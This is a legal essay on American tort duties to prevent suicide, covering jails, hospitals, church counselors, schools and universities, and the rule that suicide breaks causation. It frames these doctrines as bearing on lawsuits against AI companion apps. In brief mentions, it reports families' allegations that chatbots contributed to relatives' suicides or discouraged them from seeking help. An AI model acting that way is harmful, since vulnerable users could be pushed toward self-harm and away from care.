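# Tort duties to prevent suicide and their bearing on AI companion apps

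## The general rule against a duty to rescue, and the exception for jails and hospitals

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue for money when someone wrongfully injures them or causes a family member's death. American courts have seldom held one person liable for another's suicide. The main exceptions are jails and hospitals that had the person in custody, meaning they controlled the person's surroundings in a way that limited the person's ability to protect themselves or be protected by others. Courts have also, less firmly, allowed claims against professionals who were treating the person. Families have now sued the makers of companion apps, which are chatbot services built or used for continuing emotional or social conversation, alleging that the chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide. Judges in those suits have to work with rules that earlier courts developed for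 psychiatric wards, police cells and counseling offices.

Most claims of this kind allege negligence. Under the standard test, which the Washington Supreme Court set out in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, a plaintiff must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to act with reasonable care toward someone; the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done in the same position; someone suffered harm; and the breach was a proximate cause of that harm, meaning a cause close enough to it for the law to attach liability.

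The judge decides whether a duty exists, because that is a question of law. The jury decides the rest, unless the evidence is so one-sided that reasonable jurors could not disagree. A judge who finds no duty therefore ends the case before any jury hears how the defendant behaved. Judges consider foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm, when they decide whether to recognize a duty. Jurors consider it again when they decide whether the duty covered the harm that happened.

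### Misfeasance, nonfeasance and special relationships

Everyone owes reasonable care about the risks they create. Lawyers call creating or worsening a risk misfeasance, and failing to help someone already at risk nonfeasance. A careless motorist who hits a pedestrian is liable, but a passer-by who watches a stranger drown, with a rope at his feet, has ordinarily committed no tort. Misfeasance can include an omission, such as a motorist's failure to brake, because the driving created the danger.

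In *Joseph v State of Alaska*, Justice Eastaugh (2001) traced the rule protecting passers-by to the "highly individualistic" character of American tort law. Its defenders also argue that if twenty people stood on the bank and none helped, a court would have no obvious way to choose which one should pay.

The exception is an affirmative duty to protect someone from a danger the defendant did not create. It arises from a special relationship, such as that between jailer and prisoner. The usual reference is § 314A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners. The Institute's summaries of the law are not binding until a court adopts them. Section 314A covers common carriers and their passengers, innkeepers and their guests, and landowners who open their premises to the public. Its fourth subsection adds anyone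 who takes custody of another person, by legal requirement or by choice, in a way that removes that person's "normal opportunities for protection". A custodian must take reasonable action to protect the person against unreasonable risks of physical harm, and must give first aid and care if it knows or has reason to know that the person is ill or injured.

Section 40 of the Restatement (Third), from 2012, restates the duty as one of reasonable care about risks that arise within the scope of the relationship. It adds schools and their students, among others, to the list of relationships, and keeps custodians on it if they have a superior ability to protect the person they hold.

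Neither rule was written mainly to address suicide. The official comment to the older one, § 314A, lists the dangers a custodian must guard against: the custodian's own conduct, natural forces, accidents, other people, and the negligence of the person in custody. It does not mention deliberate self-harm. Eastaugh conceded that one could therefore argue that custody alone creates no duty to prevent a suicide, and that almost every state also requires some "special circumstances." He found that a reasonably foreseeable suicide meets that requirement in most states.

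### Vistica and Meier

California's hospital duty goes back at least to the California Supreme Court's *Wood v. Samaritan Institution* (1945), which made the care a hospital owes a patient depend on what it knows about the patient's condition. Two cases in the 1960s applied that idea to suicide.

Lorraine Vistica entered the psychiatric ward of a San Francisco hospital in August 1961 after a suicide attempt. She returned for full-time care that October, and her doctor ordered precautions against suicide and escape. *Vistica v. Presbyterian Hospital* (McComb, 1967) recounts that her mother visited on October 29 and found signs in the ward's day room that Vistica had been preparing to get out. Her mother told the nurse and the doctor, who said he would order round-the-clock surveillance. At four the next afternoon, the doctor warned the nurses that Vistica might try to escape that evening and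 asked them not to leave her alone. At 5:50, the hospital sent the day-room orderly to another floor. One nurse was at dinner, and the other was busy with patients at the far end of the hall. Vistica died during the roughly eight minutes when nobody was watching the room.

The jury found for the hospital, but the California Supreme Court reversed because of one jury instruction. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, jurors may infer negligence from the mere fact that a certain kind of accident happened. The trial judge had told the jurors they could do so only if the death did not result from "any voluntary action or contribution" by the patient. The Supreme Court thought jurors could easily take that to mean that a suicide always rules out the inference, even though the hospital's duty was precisely to protect Vistica from her own actions, "voluntary or involuntary".

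Kurt Meier's family brought him to Ross General Hospital after a suicide attempt in July 1962. According to Justice Tobriner (1968), in *Meier v. Ross General Hospital*, the staff put him in a room with an obvious physical hazard that a minor adjustment would have removed. He refused to take his medication as prescribed, and the record showed no formal observation. He died alone in the room eight days after the attempt. In its defense, the hospital cited its "open door" policy, which let psychiatric patients move about freely and even leave, on the theory that freedom and responsibility helped them recover. Its experts said this was accepted practice, and the plaintiffs called no expert of their own. The jury found for the hospital and the doctor by ten votes to two.

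The court reversed again. The doctor in charge had admitted on the stand that the hospital could have secured the room while keeping its open doors. A jury could therefore find ordinary carelessness, which laypeople can judge without expert help. If the hazard had been a good-faith part of the therapy, jurors would have had to judge the decision by professional medical standards. Hospitals therefore have some room to take therapeutic risks with suicidal patients, but they cannot defend an oversight by calling it treatment.

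The two decisions established a duty, but neither found a hospital liable. Both threw out defense verdicts because of faulty jury instructions. A *Louisiana Law Review* note, *Hospital's Duty to Protect Mental Patient from Suicide*, pointed out that the *Vistica* opinion left a new jury free to deny recovery if it found the patient's voluntary conduct to be "the responsible cause". Later courts have sometimes overstated what the cases decided. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, a case about church counselors, Chief Justice Lucas (1988) wrote that "liability was imposed" in them.

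### Joseph and Gregoire

Jails are a harder case than hospitals because they do not hold people in order to treat them. Rudolph Joseph, 31, was intoxicated when police brought him to a state jail in Nome, Alaska, in May 1996. He never mentioned suicide. Officers searched him but missed an item they should arguably have taken, then put him in a cell with a video camera. Shortly after seven that evening, the officer watching the monitor noticed that something was covering the lens but did nothing. A colleague found Joseph ten to fifteen minutes later.

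The jury found that Joseph had died from his own intentional actions. The verdict form told jurors to stop if they made that finding, so they never decided whether the jail had been careless. The Alaska Supreme Court ordered a new trial by three votes to two. Eastaugh held that jailers must take reasonable care to prevent reasonably foreseeable suicides, and that the prisoner's intent is not a complete defense. He followed the reasoning of a federal appeals court in *Myers v. County of Lake* (1994) that a duty to prevent an act makes no sense if the act itself cancels the duty. For suicides in custody, the ruling also rejected the traditional rule that a voluntary suicide breaks the causal chain as a matter of law.

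The warning signs were much clearer in a Washington State case. Troopers arrested Edward Gregoire on misdemeanor warrants in December 1995. Justice Sanders (2010), in *Gregoire v. City of Oak Harbor*, described him thrashing, weeping, trying to run and begging officers to kill him. After he calmed down, jail staff left him alone in a cell without giving him the health screening that state regulations required. An officer saw him crying, and about ten minutes later another found him unresponsive. No officer attempted CPR before the paramedics came, although they later got a faint pulse.

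A jury found the city negligent but decided that its negligence was not a proximate cause of the death. The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had let the city argue that Gregoire "assumed the risk", a defense that would have defeated the whole claim. But the justices disagreed about where the jail's duty came from. In a separate opinion in *Gregoire*, Chief Justice Madsen accepted that a jailer has a special relationship with prisoners but denied that this alone creates a duty to prevent self-harm. She argued that a psychiatric ward, unlike a jail, takes patients partly to keep them from hurting themselves and employs people trained to do it. In her view, a jail has the duty only if a specific law creates it or the jail takes over the prisoner's responsibility for his own safety.

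### Control, knowledge and dependence

These opinions rely on a combination of three facts: the custodian controls the surroundings, it knows or should know of the danger, and the person in its care depends on it. All three are present when a jail knows that a prisoner is suicidal. Removing them one at a time shows how much each matters.

The jail's duty generally ends when it releases the prisoner, even though it still knows of the danger and he may be as vulnerable as before. The California Court of Appeal's *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998) described *Katona v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), in which a woman died six weeks after a mental health facility discharged her and the court saw "no justification for extending that duty beyond the patient's unconditional release". Courthouse News reported that the Alaska Supreme Court likewise cleared police who had returned an intoxicated 16-year-old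 to her parents on the night she died. That case is weaker evidence because the court relied partly on the government's immunity from suit.

A hospital can have the necessary control without locking its doors. Meier was apparently free to walk out of the hospital, but the hospital's control of the room was enough.

A jail owes a detainee food, medical care and protection from other prisoners, but a claim for failing to prevent his suicide fails if nothing would have alerted a reasonable jailer to the risk. Courts also consider what the jail should have known. In Fabe (2015), *City of Hooper Bay v. Bunyan*, another Alaska case, an officer checked the police computer for a 21-year-old detainee, Louis Bunyan, and said he found nothing, although the system held four reports of earlier suicide threats. Sanders would have gone further and treated suicide as foreseeable in jails generally, citing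 a World Health Organization estimate that pretrial detainees attempt it at about 7.5 times the rate of men outside. Accepting that argument in full would nearly eliminate the knowledge requirement, and most courts still look for signs of risk in the individual.

Dependence is the hardest to remove, because it comes in two kinds. A prisoner may be too drunk or too ill to look after himself, and confinement also keeps him from getting help elsewhere. The two dissenters in *Joseph* would have barred a claim by the family of a prisoner who was sober and had thought the matter over. They wrote, "Prisoners do not necessarily check their volitional capacity at the prison gate." The majority kept the duty even for such a prisoner, and the better explanation for its position is the dependence that confinement produces. Even a clear-headed prisoner cannot go to a friend's house or see his own doctor,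 and his family cannot sit up with him. This dependence is inseparable from custody. Control is therefore the main source of the duty, knowledge extends it to suicide in particular, and dependence is largely the reason control matters.

### Reasonable care, and the prisoner's own share of the fault

What a custodian must do depends on what it knows, so an intoxicated or visibly distressed prisoner requires more care than a calm one. These cases concern routine precautions: screening new arrivals, reading the file, searching properly, removing hazards, and checking on prisoners. The Hooper Bay police had a policy of checking highly intoxicated detainees every five minutes. Bunyan spent about 38 minutes in the cell, and the trial judge thought it plausible that officers had checked on him only twice. The officer on duty testified that he and a colleague had been browsing Facebook.

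Custodians do not guarantee the safety of the people they hold, so a suicide in a cell does not by itself prove negligence. The court in *Meier* warned jurors not to infer that a hospital was careless simply because some other treatment would have prevented the death. In 2024 an Anchorage jury found the state corrections department not liable for a prisoner's attempted suicide that left her with lasting injuries, according to *Anchorage Jury Finds State Corrections Not Liable for Attempted Suicide* (2024), a press release from the Alaska Department of Law, which represents the state. Negligence is still easier to prove than "deliberate indifference", the constitutional standard, which usually requires proof that an official actually knew of a serious risk and disregarded it.

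States disagree about whether the dead person's own conduct should reduce what the family recovers. Under comparative fault, jurors assign each side a percentage of the blame and cut the damages to match. The older doctrine of contributory negligence barred the claim entirely. Indiana and Minnesota refuse to assign any fault to a prisoner for a suicide the jail had a duty to prevent. By contrast, Alaska's high court upheld the Hooper Bay jury's finding of negligence but sent the case, in which the jury had awarded $960,000, back because the instructions had in effect stopped jurors from assigning Bunyan a share of the fault. Fabe wrote that they had to assign him a share unless he was so impaired that he could not exercise due care for himself.

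In Washington, jurors may compare a prisoner's fault with the jail's. Five of the nine justices in *Gregoire* agreed with Madsen on this point. Readers have often taken the holding to be Sanders's view that a jury may not consider the prisoner's fault, but only four justices signed his opinion. In *Anderson v. Grant County*, Justice González (2026) confirmed that Madsen's view had the majority when he corrected the court's own earlier misdescription of the case. Jurors may not compare fault when an institution has taken over the person's duty of self-care, as a psychiatric hospital may.

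Madsen's reasoning seems stronger, at least as a matter of logic. The *Myers* argument is powerful against a complete defense, which would leave a careless jail paying nothing, but weaker against a reduction, under which the jail still pays for its share. The Indiana court, however, raised the concern that jurors asked to divide blame between a jail and a man who killed himself may put all of it on him, which would make the reduction a complete defense in practice.

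Families in Washington face a further risk after *Anderson*, which concerned an overdose in jail. The court let the county invoke a statute that bars any recovery when intoxication was a proximate cause of the death and jurors assign more than half the fault to the person who died. The statute's wording is not limited to overdoses, so a jail could plausibly raise it after an intoxicated prisoner's suicide, even though such prisoners are among those to whom it owes the most care.

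## Counselors, therapists and schools without custody

A pastor, a therapist or a school counselor may know that someone is suicidal but have no control over where that person goes or who is with them. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that knowledge without control is not enough to give church counselors a duty to prevent suicide. Later courts have had to work around that holding, mostly in cases about students.

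### Kenneth Nally and his counselors

Kenneth Nally, a student at UCLA, became depressed in 1973 after a breakup, and he sometimes mentioned suicide to friends. The next year he began attending Grace Community Church, the largest Protestant church in Los Angeles County, which caused friction with his Catholic family. By Lucas's account, he received little counseling there before 1979, only a friendship with one pastor and five meetings with another, Pastor Rea. In early 1979 he saw two physicians. One prescribed an antidepressant, but neither referred him to a psychiatrist. Around the same time he told a third pastor, Thomson, that he had considered suicide some years before.

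Nally attempted suicide on March 11, 1979. In the hospital he separately told Rea and the senior pastor, John MacArthur, that he was sorry he had not succeeded. They told nobody, apparently because they assumed the staff already knew how unstable he was. A staff psychiatrist, Dr. Hall, recommended that Nally commit himself to a psychiatric hospital. Nally and his father were reluctant, so Hall agreed to treat him as an outpatient and warned the father that another attempt would not be unusual.

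After his release on March 17, Nally stayed with MacArthur, who urged him to keep his appointments with Hall and sent him to a physician who was also a church deacon. That physician recommended a psychiatric hospital too, and Nally refused. Hall heard of this and offered to come to the family's house and arrange an involuntary commitment. Nally's parents turned Hall down, and his mother said her son was "not crazy". Eleven days before his death, Nally asked Thomson whether Christians who kill themselves are still saved. Thomson replied that a saved person is always saved, but that it was wrong to think in such terms, and he made Nally an appointment with another physician. In his last week, Nally saw two physicians, an assistant at a psychological clinic, and the director of a graduate school of psychology, whom Thomson had recommended. He died on April 1, aged 24.

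### The "duty to refer" and its rejection

His parents sued the church and four of its pastors for "clergyman malpractice". A trial judge dismissed the case in 1981, but an appeal court revived it. In 1985 a second judge heard four weeks of the parents' evidence and granted a nonsuit, a ruling that their evidence could not support a verdict for them even when read as favorably to them as possible.

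The Court of Appeal revived the suit again in 1987, by two votes to one. The Los Angeles Times' *Appeal Court Reinstates ‘Clergy Malpractice’ Suit for New Trial* reported that Justice Earl Johnson thought the case had little to do with the ordinary work of clergy. In his view, anyone who enters a counseling relationship with a suicidal person, for a church or not, owes that person reasonable care. A counselor who cannot prescribe drugs or start a hospitalization may therefore have to refer the person to someone who can. Judge John Cole dissented, objecting that nobody can compel a person to see a psychotherapist and that the Legislature should decide whether to create such a duty.

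The Supreme Court reversed in November 1988. All seven justices agreed that the suit had to end, and five of them held that the pastors had owed Nally no duty to prevent his suicide. The Court of Appeal's ruling was easy to criticize because it had worded the duty in at least six ways. The mildest version required a counselor to refer the person to a professional, while the most demanding required "appropriate measures" to prevent the suicide, a phrase so vague that it could cover almost anything.

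Lucas first contrasted nontherapist counselors with the hospitals in *Vistica* and *Meier*, which had suicidal patients on their wards and knew of the danger. He used "nontherapist counselor" to mean someone other than a licensed psychotherapist who counsels people on emotional or spiritual problems. Because such a counselor has no control over the surroundings of the person who comes for advice, Lucas found no special relationship of custody or control, and so no duty to protect.

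The parents argued that the pastors knew of the suicide risk. Lucas accepted that a suicide may be foreseeable if a counselor fails to refer a suicidal person to a professional, but held that foreseeability alone cannot create the special relationship. Otherwise, every nontherapist would have to refer every potentially suicidal person to a doctor.

He then turned to a set of considerations from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 California decision about what landowners owe to people on their property. The Rowland factors are:

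- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to that injury
- how much moral blame attaches to the conduct
- the policy of preventing future harm
- the burden a duty would place on defendants, and its consequences for the community
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance

Lucas focused mostly on the causal connection, which he called "tenuous at best", and the consequences for the community. Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in the weeks after his suicide attempt, the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits, and his parents had rejected the advice to hospitalize him. According to the Los Angeles Times, the parents maintained that they would have had him committed if the counselors had told them about his history of depression, but that is hard to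 reconcile with their refusal of Hall's offer.

As for the effect on the community, Lucas feared that the people who most needed help would avoid counselors if what they disclosed might get them committed, and that a duty to refer might "stifle all gratuitous or religious counseling". He saw a policy of encouraging private help in several California statutes, which exempted clergy from the licensing rules for counselors and psychologists, allowed any individual to begin commitment proceedings without requiring anyone to, and shielded volunteers who give first aid from ordinary negligence suits. Liability for voluntary, noncommercial relationships would undercut that policy. He also doubted that courts could set one standard for pastors of many faiths. Insurance was available to churches, but its value was unclear because there had been so few suits.

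The points about control and foreseeability were enough to decide the case, and they are the strongest part of the opinion. Lucas cited no evidence that a duty would scare people away from counseling. That worry is much more plausible under the Court of Appeal's broadest wording than its mildest, since telling someone to see a doctor is not the same as having them committed. His causation argument relied mainly on the facts of one family, in which Nally had seen an unusual number of doctors and his parents knew about his suicide attempt. But a rule for all nontherapist counselors also covers a counselor who is the only person aware of the risk.

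In footnote 8, Lucas wrote that the decision did not rule out liability for nontherapist counselors "who hold themselves out as professionals" when their counseling causes injury. He gave no test for what counts as holding oneself out as a professional.

### Kaufman's minimal duty

Justice Marcus Kaufman, joined by Justice Allen Broussard, agreed that the parents should lose but thought the pastors had owed their son a duty. Kaufman described a much larger operation than Lucas had. The church had about 50 counselors and a secretary who booked appointments, and half the people who came for counseling in 1979 were from outside the congregation. Several pastors testified that they were competent to treat depression and schizophrenia, and a guide that Thomson wrote for trainee counselors listed "deep depression" and suicide among the problems they could handle. Lucas had relied on MacArthur's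 testimony that the church ran no counseling center and took no payment. On a nonsuit, judges have to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor, and Kaufman accused the majority of doing the reverse. He appears to have been right, at least about how the church presented itself.

He could not reconcile the majority's rule with footnote 8, which he read as covering anyone who claims to be competent to treat a suicidal person, and these pastors had made that claim. The majority evidently meant something narrower by "professionals". Lucas had described the pastors as offering help with a variety of problems, but not as medical or psychiatric counselors.

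Kaufman proposed a small duty. A counselor who has invited and carried on an extensive counseling relationship with someone he perceives to be suicidal would have to recognize the limits of his competence and advise that person to seek medical care. In most cases he would not have to break a confidence. The duty would not affect hotlines or well-meaning friends, because neither has that kind of relationship with the person. Kaufman also saw little burden on religion, since the pastors had recommended doctors and did not claim that their faith forbade it.

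The parents' case failed because the pastors had done what the duty required. They had repeatedly told Nally to get medical care, and they knew that a psychiatrist had seen him. Kaufman also found no legally recognized causal link. He complained that Lucas had treated a weak causal link in one case as a reason to deny that any duty existed, when such a weakness ordinarily means only that the particular defendant wins.

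### Outpatients and their psychiatrists

The Nallys had relied on the California Court of Appeal's *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), in which two parents sued a psychiatrist after their daughter, his outpatient, killed herself. They sued two years after her death, which was too late. The court nevertheless remarked that their allegations would have supported a malpractice claim. They alleged that the psychiatrist was treating their daughter, knew she was likely to attempt suicide, and failed to take the preventive steps that good practice called for.

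Kaufman thought this remark established that a psychiatrist must take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide. Lucas replied that a court that dismisses a claim as late has not decided the question of duty, and that *Bellah* at most recognized ordinary malpractice, meaning treatment below the profession's standard. On either view, the psychiatrist's duty comes from having taken the person on as a patient and does not depend on custody. The California Court of Appeal later confirmed this in *Kockelman v. Segal*, when it reversed a trial judge's ruling that a psychiatrist owed an outpatient no duty because the man was not in a hospital.

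The Bellahs had also argued that the psychiatrist should have warned them, citing *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1976). *Tarasoff* had held that a therapist who knows a patient is likely to injure an identifiable person must use reasonable care to prevent it, which includes at least warning the likely victim and informing the authorities. The *Bellah* court refused to extend this duty to suicide. *Tarasoff* had allowed a therapist to break a confidence when that was necessary to avert danger to others, but the judges feared that telling families about a patient's suicidal thoughts could discourage patients from seeking treatment. A little oddly, a stranger whom the patient threatens therefore has a stronger claim to a warning than the patient's own parents have.

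Families seldom win even where the duty exists. In the Maryland case *Eisel v. Board of Education*, Rodowsky (1991) observed that courts rarely hold therapists liable for the suicides of outpatients.

### School counselors

*Eisel* concerned a 13-year-old, Nicole Eisel, who died on November 8, 1988, two weeks before the *Nally* decision. Her father alleged that she had told friends at her middle school she intended to kill herself, and that some of them told a school counselor, who told Nicole's own counselor. Both counselors questioned Nicole, and she denied it. They did not tell her parents or the school's administrators. She died on a school holiday, in a park some distance from the school, in an apparent murder-suicide pact with a girl who went to a different school. The defendants disputed that any student had warned the counselors, but the judges had to assume at that stage that one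 had.

The school did not have custody of Nicole when she died, just as the church did not have custody of Kenneth Nally. Maryland's highest court still let the suit proceed, holding that school counselors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they are on notice of a child's or adolescent's suicidal intent.

Rodowsky weighed the same factors as Lucas. He thought Nicole's suicide could still be foreseeable despite her denial, since a jury could well believe that adolescents confide in friends before adults. The burden on the counselors was one telephone call. Confidentiality was no obstacle, because the school had instructed staff in writing to disregard it when a student was contemplating suicide. Public policy also favored a duty, since a 1986 Maryland statute had set up suicide prevention programs in schools. Lucas, by contrast, had read California's statutes as showing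 that the legislature wished to leave volunteers alone. Two judges agreed only with the result and worried that Rodowsky's general account of duty was too broad.

Nicole's age matters, and so does the school's position, which is partly that of a parent. But the most persuasive difference from *Nally* is that a warning could have helped Nicole's father protect her. On the facts alleged, the counselors had information that he lacked, and he had the control over her needed to act on it if they had called him. Nally's parents already knew that their adult son had attempted suicide, and they had refused help in having him committed.

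### Universities

University students are mostly adults, like Nally, but they often live in buildings that the university runs. *Jain v. State* (Neuman, 2000) concerned Sanjay Jain, an 18-year-old freshman at the University of Iowa. In November 1994, resident assistants found him and his girlfriend arguing outside his room, and both said he had been preparing to kill himself. The assistants talked with them for about an hour, and he promised to seek counseling. The next day the dormitory's coordinator urged him to get counseling, gave him her home number and asked to call his parents, but he refused to let her call them. The university had an unwritten policy of telling parents about a suicide attempt, but the dean of students made that decision, and nobody informed the dean. Jain died two weeks after the argument.

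His father conceded that the university did not have custody. He relied mainly on § 323 of the Restatement (Second) instead. Under that section, people who undertake to help someone are liable if their carelessness increases the risk of harm, or if the person comes to harm by relying on their help. He argued that the university had begun a rescue by adopting a policy of calling parents, and had botched it by not calling.

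The Iowa Supreme Court disagreed. Neuman wrote that the proper comparison is with what would have happened if the university had never offered help. By that measure, the staff had not made Jain's position worse. He had not relied on them either, since he never took up the counseling. This test is hard for plaintiffs to meet, because an institution can adopt a sensible precaution, fail to follow it and owe nothing, so long as nobody gave up some other protection because of it.

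Massachusetts went further in a case about Han Duy Nguyen, a 25-year-old doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who died in June 2009. Kafker (2018), in *Dzung Duy Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, held that a university has a special relationship with a student, and must take reasonable measures to prevent the student's suicide, if it has actual knowledge of either of two things:

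- a suicide attempt that the student made while enrolled or shortly before enrolling
- the student's stated plans or intentions to commit suicide

General talk of suicidal thoughts is not enough to create a duty. Kafker cited a 2017 survey of more than 63,000 students in which 10.3 percent had seriously considered suicide in the previous year and 1.5 percent had attempted it. A duty that began with suicidal thoughts would cover about seven times as many students as one that began with an attempt. Staff without clinical training also do not have to look for intentions that a student has not expressed. The jail cases are stricter on this point, because jailers may be liable for what they should have known. A possible drawback of the rule for universities is that they can limit their duties by asking students fewer questions.

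Once the duty arises, it requires only modest steps. The university must start its suicide prevention protocol if it has one. Otherwise, the employee who learns of the danger must contact the officials who can help the student get clinical care, and if the student refuses care, the university must notify the student's emergency contact. In an emergency, staff must call the police, the fire department or medical services. The duty can end when clinicians conclude that the student is no longer at risk. University-employed clinicians must meet the standards of their profession.

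None of this helped Nguyen's father. His son had told an assistant dean about two suicide attempts, but both were more than a year before he enrolled. He had never told anyone at the university that he planned to kill himself. He had refused its mental health services and had seen at least nine outside professionals over more than ninety visits. A professor had warned colleagues that they might have "blood on their hands" if they failed him in his exams. Kafker treated this as a figure of speech, used in an argument about grades by a man with no clinical training, and ruled for the university.

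Sanjay Jain's family would probably have done better under this rule. He lived in a dormitory and had told staff that he was trying to kill himself, so the duty would have arisen, and a jury might have had to decide whether urging him to seek counseling was enough. The pastors in *Nally* would also have known enough, but they had repeatedly steered Nally toward doctors, and his parents already knew.

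*Is There a Duty?*, a *Michigan Law Review* note, argued that administrators without clinical training should have no duty to prevent student suicides, and that courts had wrongly relied on foreseeability alone when they found one. The second objection applies only partly to Kafker's rule. He wrote that the duty "hinges on foreseeability", but he also relied on students' dependence on the university, the tuition it collects and its ability to help.

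### California after Brown

A sexual abuse case settled the order in which California courts analyze duty. Three athletes whose taekwondo coach had abused them as teenagers sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's national body, and the United States Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. They argued that the Rowland factors could create a duty even without a special relationship, and they cited *Nally* as an example.

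*Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (Kruger, 2021) rejected the argument that the Rowland factors can themselves create a duty. A California court must first ask whether a special relationship, or some other recognized circumstance such as an undertaking to help, gives rise to an affirmative duty. If not, the claim fails. Otherwise, the court uses the Rowland factors to decide whether policy reasons justify limiting or removing the duty for that whole category of cases. The claim against the Olympic Committee failed at the first step, and the claim against USA Taekwondo survived both.

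*Nally* is still good law in California after *Brown*. Kruger restated its holding without criticism and explained that Lucas had already found no special relationship when he went through the Rowland factors "in belt-and-suspenders fashion". Appeal courts that thought he was treating the factors as a separate source of duty had misunderstood him. His worries about deterring counselors and discouraging volunteers are now a further reason to deny a duty, which a court would reach only if it first found a special relationship.

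That first step may have become somewhat easier for plaintiffs. Lucas spoke of "custody or control", while Kruger more loosely described the typical plaintiff as particularly vulnerable and dependent on a defendant who has some control over the plaintiff's welfare. Kaufman used almost the same test in 1988 when he found that the pastors owed Nally a duty. A lawyer for a counselor's client could cite Kruger's description, but the *Nally* holding would be an obstacle unless the counselor came within footnote 8.

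These rules all concern affirmative duties. Kruger stressed that the lack of a special relationship does not excuse a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk. She called "misfeasance" and "nonfeasance" imprecise labels for the distinction between increasing a risk and failing to protect someone from it. In a concurrence, Justice Cuéllar warned that the line between a bystander and someone who creates a risk can be subtle and hard to apply.

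The Nallys had alleged that the pastors made things worse by discouraging their son from seeking professional help and by deepening his guilt. Families suing over chatbots make similar allegations. But the trial evidence showed that pastors had sent Nally to doctors, and Lucas treated the negligence claim as one about a failure to act. He also rejected a claim that the pastors had intentionally or recklessly caused Nally severe distress, because the evidence did not support it, but he left in place an earlier decision, *Tate v. Canonica*, that permits such suits. *Nally* therefore gives little guidance about a counselor who talks a suicidal person out of getting help.

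## When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

A counselor who talks a suicidal client out of seeing a doctor has made the danger worse, so the limits on affirmative duties may not protect him. If the family sues, he can still argue that the client's own act, rather than the counselor's conduct, caused the death. American courts have accepted this defense from most negligent defendants since at least 1881, though the high courts of Nevada and Washington have recently rejected it.

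### Factual, proximate and superseding cause

Suppose a van driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, Nora. She suffers a head injury and constant pain, loses her job, becomes depressed, and kills herself eight months later. Her family sues the driver over her death.

The driver's carelessness is a factual cause of the death if Nora would not have died without it. A death can have many factual causes, and the loss of her job may be another. Proximate cause concerns which of the resulting harms the driver should be liable for. If a surgeon had botched Nora's operation after the crash, the driver would normally have to pay for that harm too, because poor treatment is an ordinary hazard of being injured. If a stranger had murdered her in the hospital for reasons of his own, the driver would not have to pay for her death. Lawyers would call the murder a superseding cause, a later event that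 relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability for the harm.

Jurors usually decide whether a later event was a superseding cause. Justice Mungia of the Washington Supreme Court explained that a judge may take the question away from them only if the event was so extraordinary that reasonable minds could not differ. The suicide rule takes it away in advance. It is the traditional rule that a voluntary suicide is a superseding cause as a matter of law, and the argument for it runs like this:

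1. Suicide is a voluntary act.
2. A voluntary act of this kind is not a normal result of someone else's carelessness.
3. A careless person is not liable for harm that comes about through a later voluntary act of that kind.
4. A careless person is therefore not liable for a suicide.

Under this rule Nora's family loses the claim for her death, although the driver may still have to pay for her injuries.

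### Scheffer and Arsnow

Charles Scheffer was on a train that collided with another in Virginia in December 1874. His executors alleged that injuries to his head and spine caused "phantasms, illusions, and forebodings" that doctors could not cure, and that these drove him to suicide the following August. The US Supreme Court rejected the suit without a trial in *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881). Justice Miller called the suicide "a new cause, and a sufficient cause of death". He thought that tracing it back through eight months of illness to the collision would lead to the first cause of everything.

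Miller also held that nobody could have foreseen Scheffer's suicide or his insanity. He had heard no evidence on either point, since the case never got past the written allegations. Other courts nevertheless turned his conclusion about one passenger into a general rule. A Nebraska court later looked for a high court that had disapproved of *Scheffer* and found none.

Washington State adopted the rule in a case about Harvey Arsnow, whom a Seattle taxi struck in May 1927. He sued the cab company, and the jury could not agree. He killed himself three days after that trial. His widow continued the suit, and a second jury found that he had been insane when he died. It awarded her $15,000 for his death and $5,000 for what he had suffered beforehand.

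She recovered nothing. The trial judge struck out the larger award, and in *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab Co.*, Beals (1930) upheld that decision and took away the smaller award too. Beals ruled that the jury should not have heard Arsnow's earlier testimony. More fundamentally, a Washington statute let an injury suit outlive the injured person only if the injury had caused the death. Because Beals decided that the collision had not caused the suicide, the cab company owed nothing even for hitting him.

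Beals admitted that this "may seem harsh", but he worried about where liability would otherwise stop. If the cab company had to pay for Arsnow's suicide because the collision had unbalanced his mind, would it also have to pay if Arsnow had killed somebody else, or had injured a stranger by driving badly? This difficulty is real and is a reason to limit liability somewhere, but Beals did not explain why the limit should fall at suicide.

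### Impulse, duty and intent

Courts developed three main exceptions to the rule. Beals stated the oldest, which applies when the defendant's carelessness causes either a delirium or frenzy in which the person does not understand what he is doing, or a mental condition that produces an uncontrollable impulse to die. Such a suicide is not voluntary, so the argument for the rule does not apply. Beals did not think Arsnow qualified, because Arsnow's actions showed reasoning and some control.

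The Washington court relaxed that approach thirty years later. Marion Trickey was a passenger in a car that fell into a washed-out stretch of county road in January 1956. She suffered head and facial injuries and killed herself 21 months later. A psychiatrist who had examined her testified that she probably had brain damage and had acted on an uncontrollable impulse. He said she knew what she was doing, "but she couldn't resist it". In *Orcutt v. Spokane County*, Hunter (1961) sent the case to a jury. He endorsed the rule in *Arsnow* but held that evidence of planning does not rule out an uncontrollable impulse if a medical witness testifies that there was one.

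The two cases are more alike than their results suggest. Two physicians had sworn that Arsnow was insane, and he had told his own doctor he was afraid of being driven to suicide. But his widow lacked an expert who connected the collision to an uncontrollable impulse. Mungia has since objected that "frenzy" and "uncontrollable impulse" are legal terms with no basis in modern medicine, and the exception seems to favor families who find a witness willing to use them. If a psychiatrist testified in those terms about Nora's head injury, her family could take the van driver to trial.

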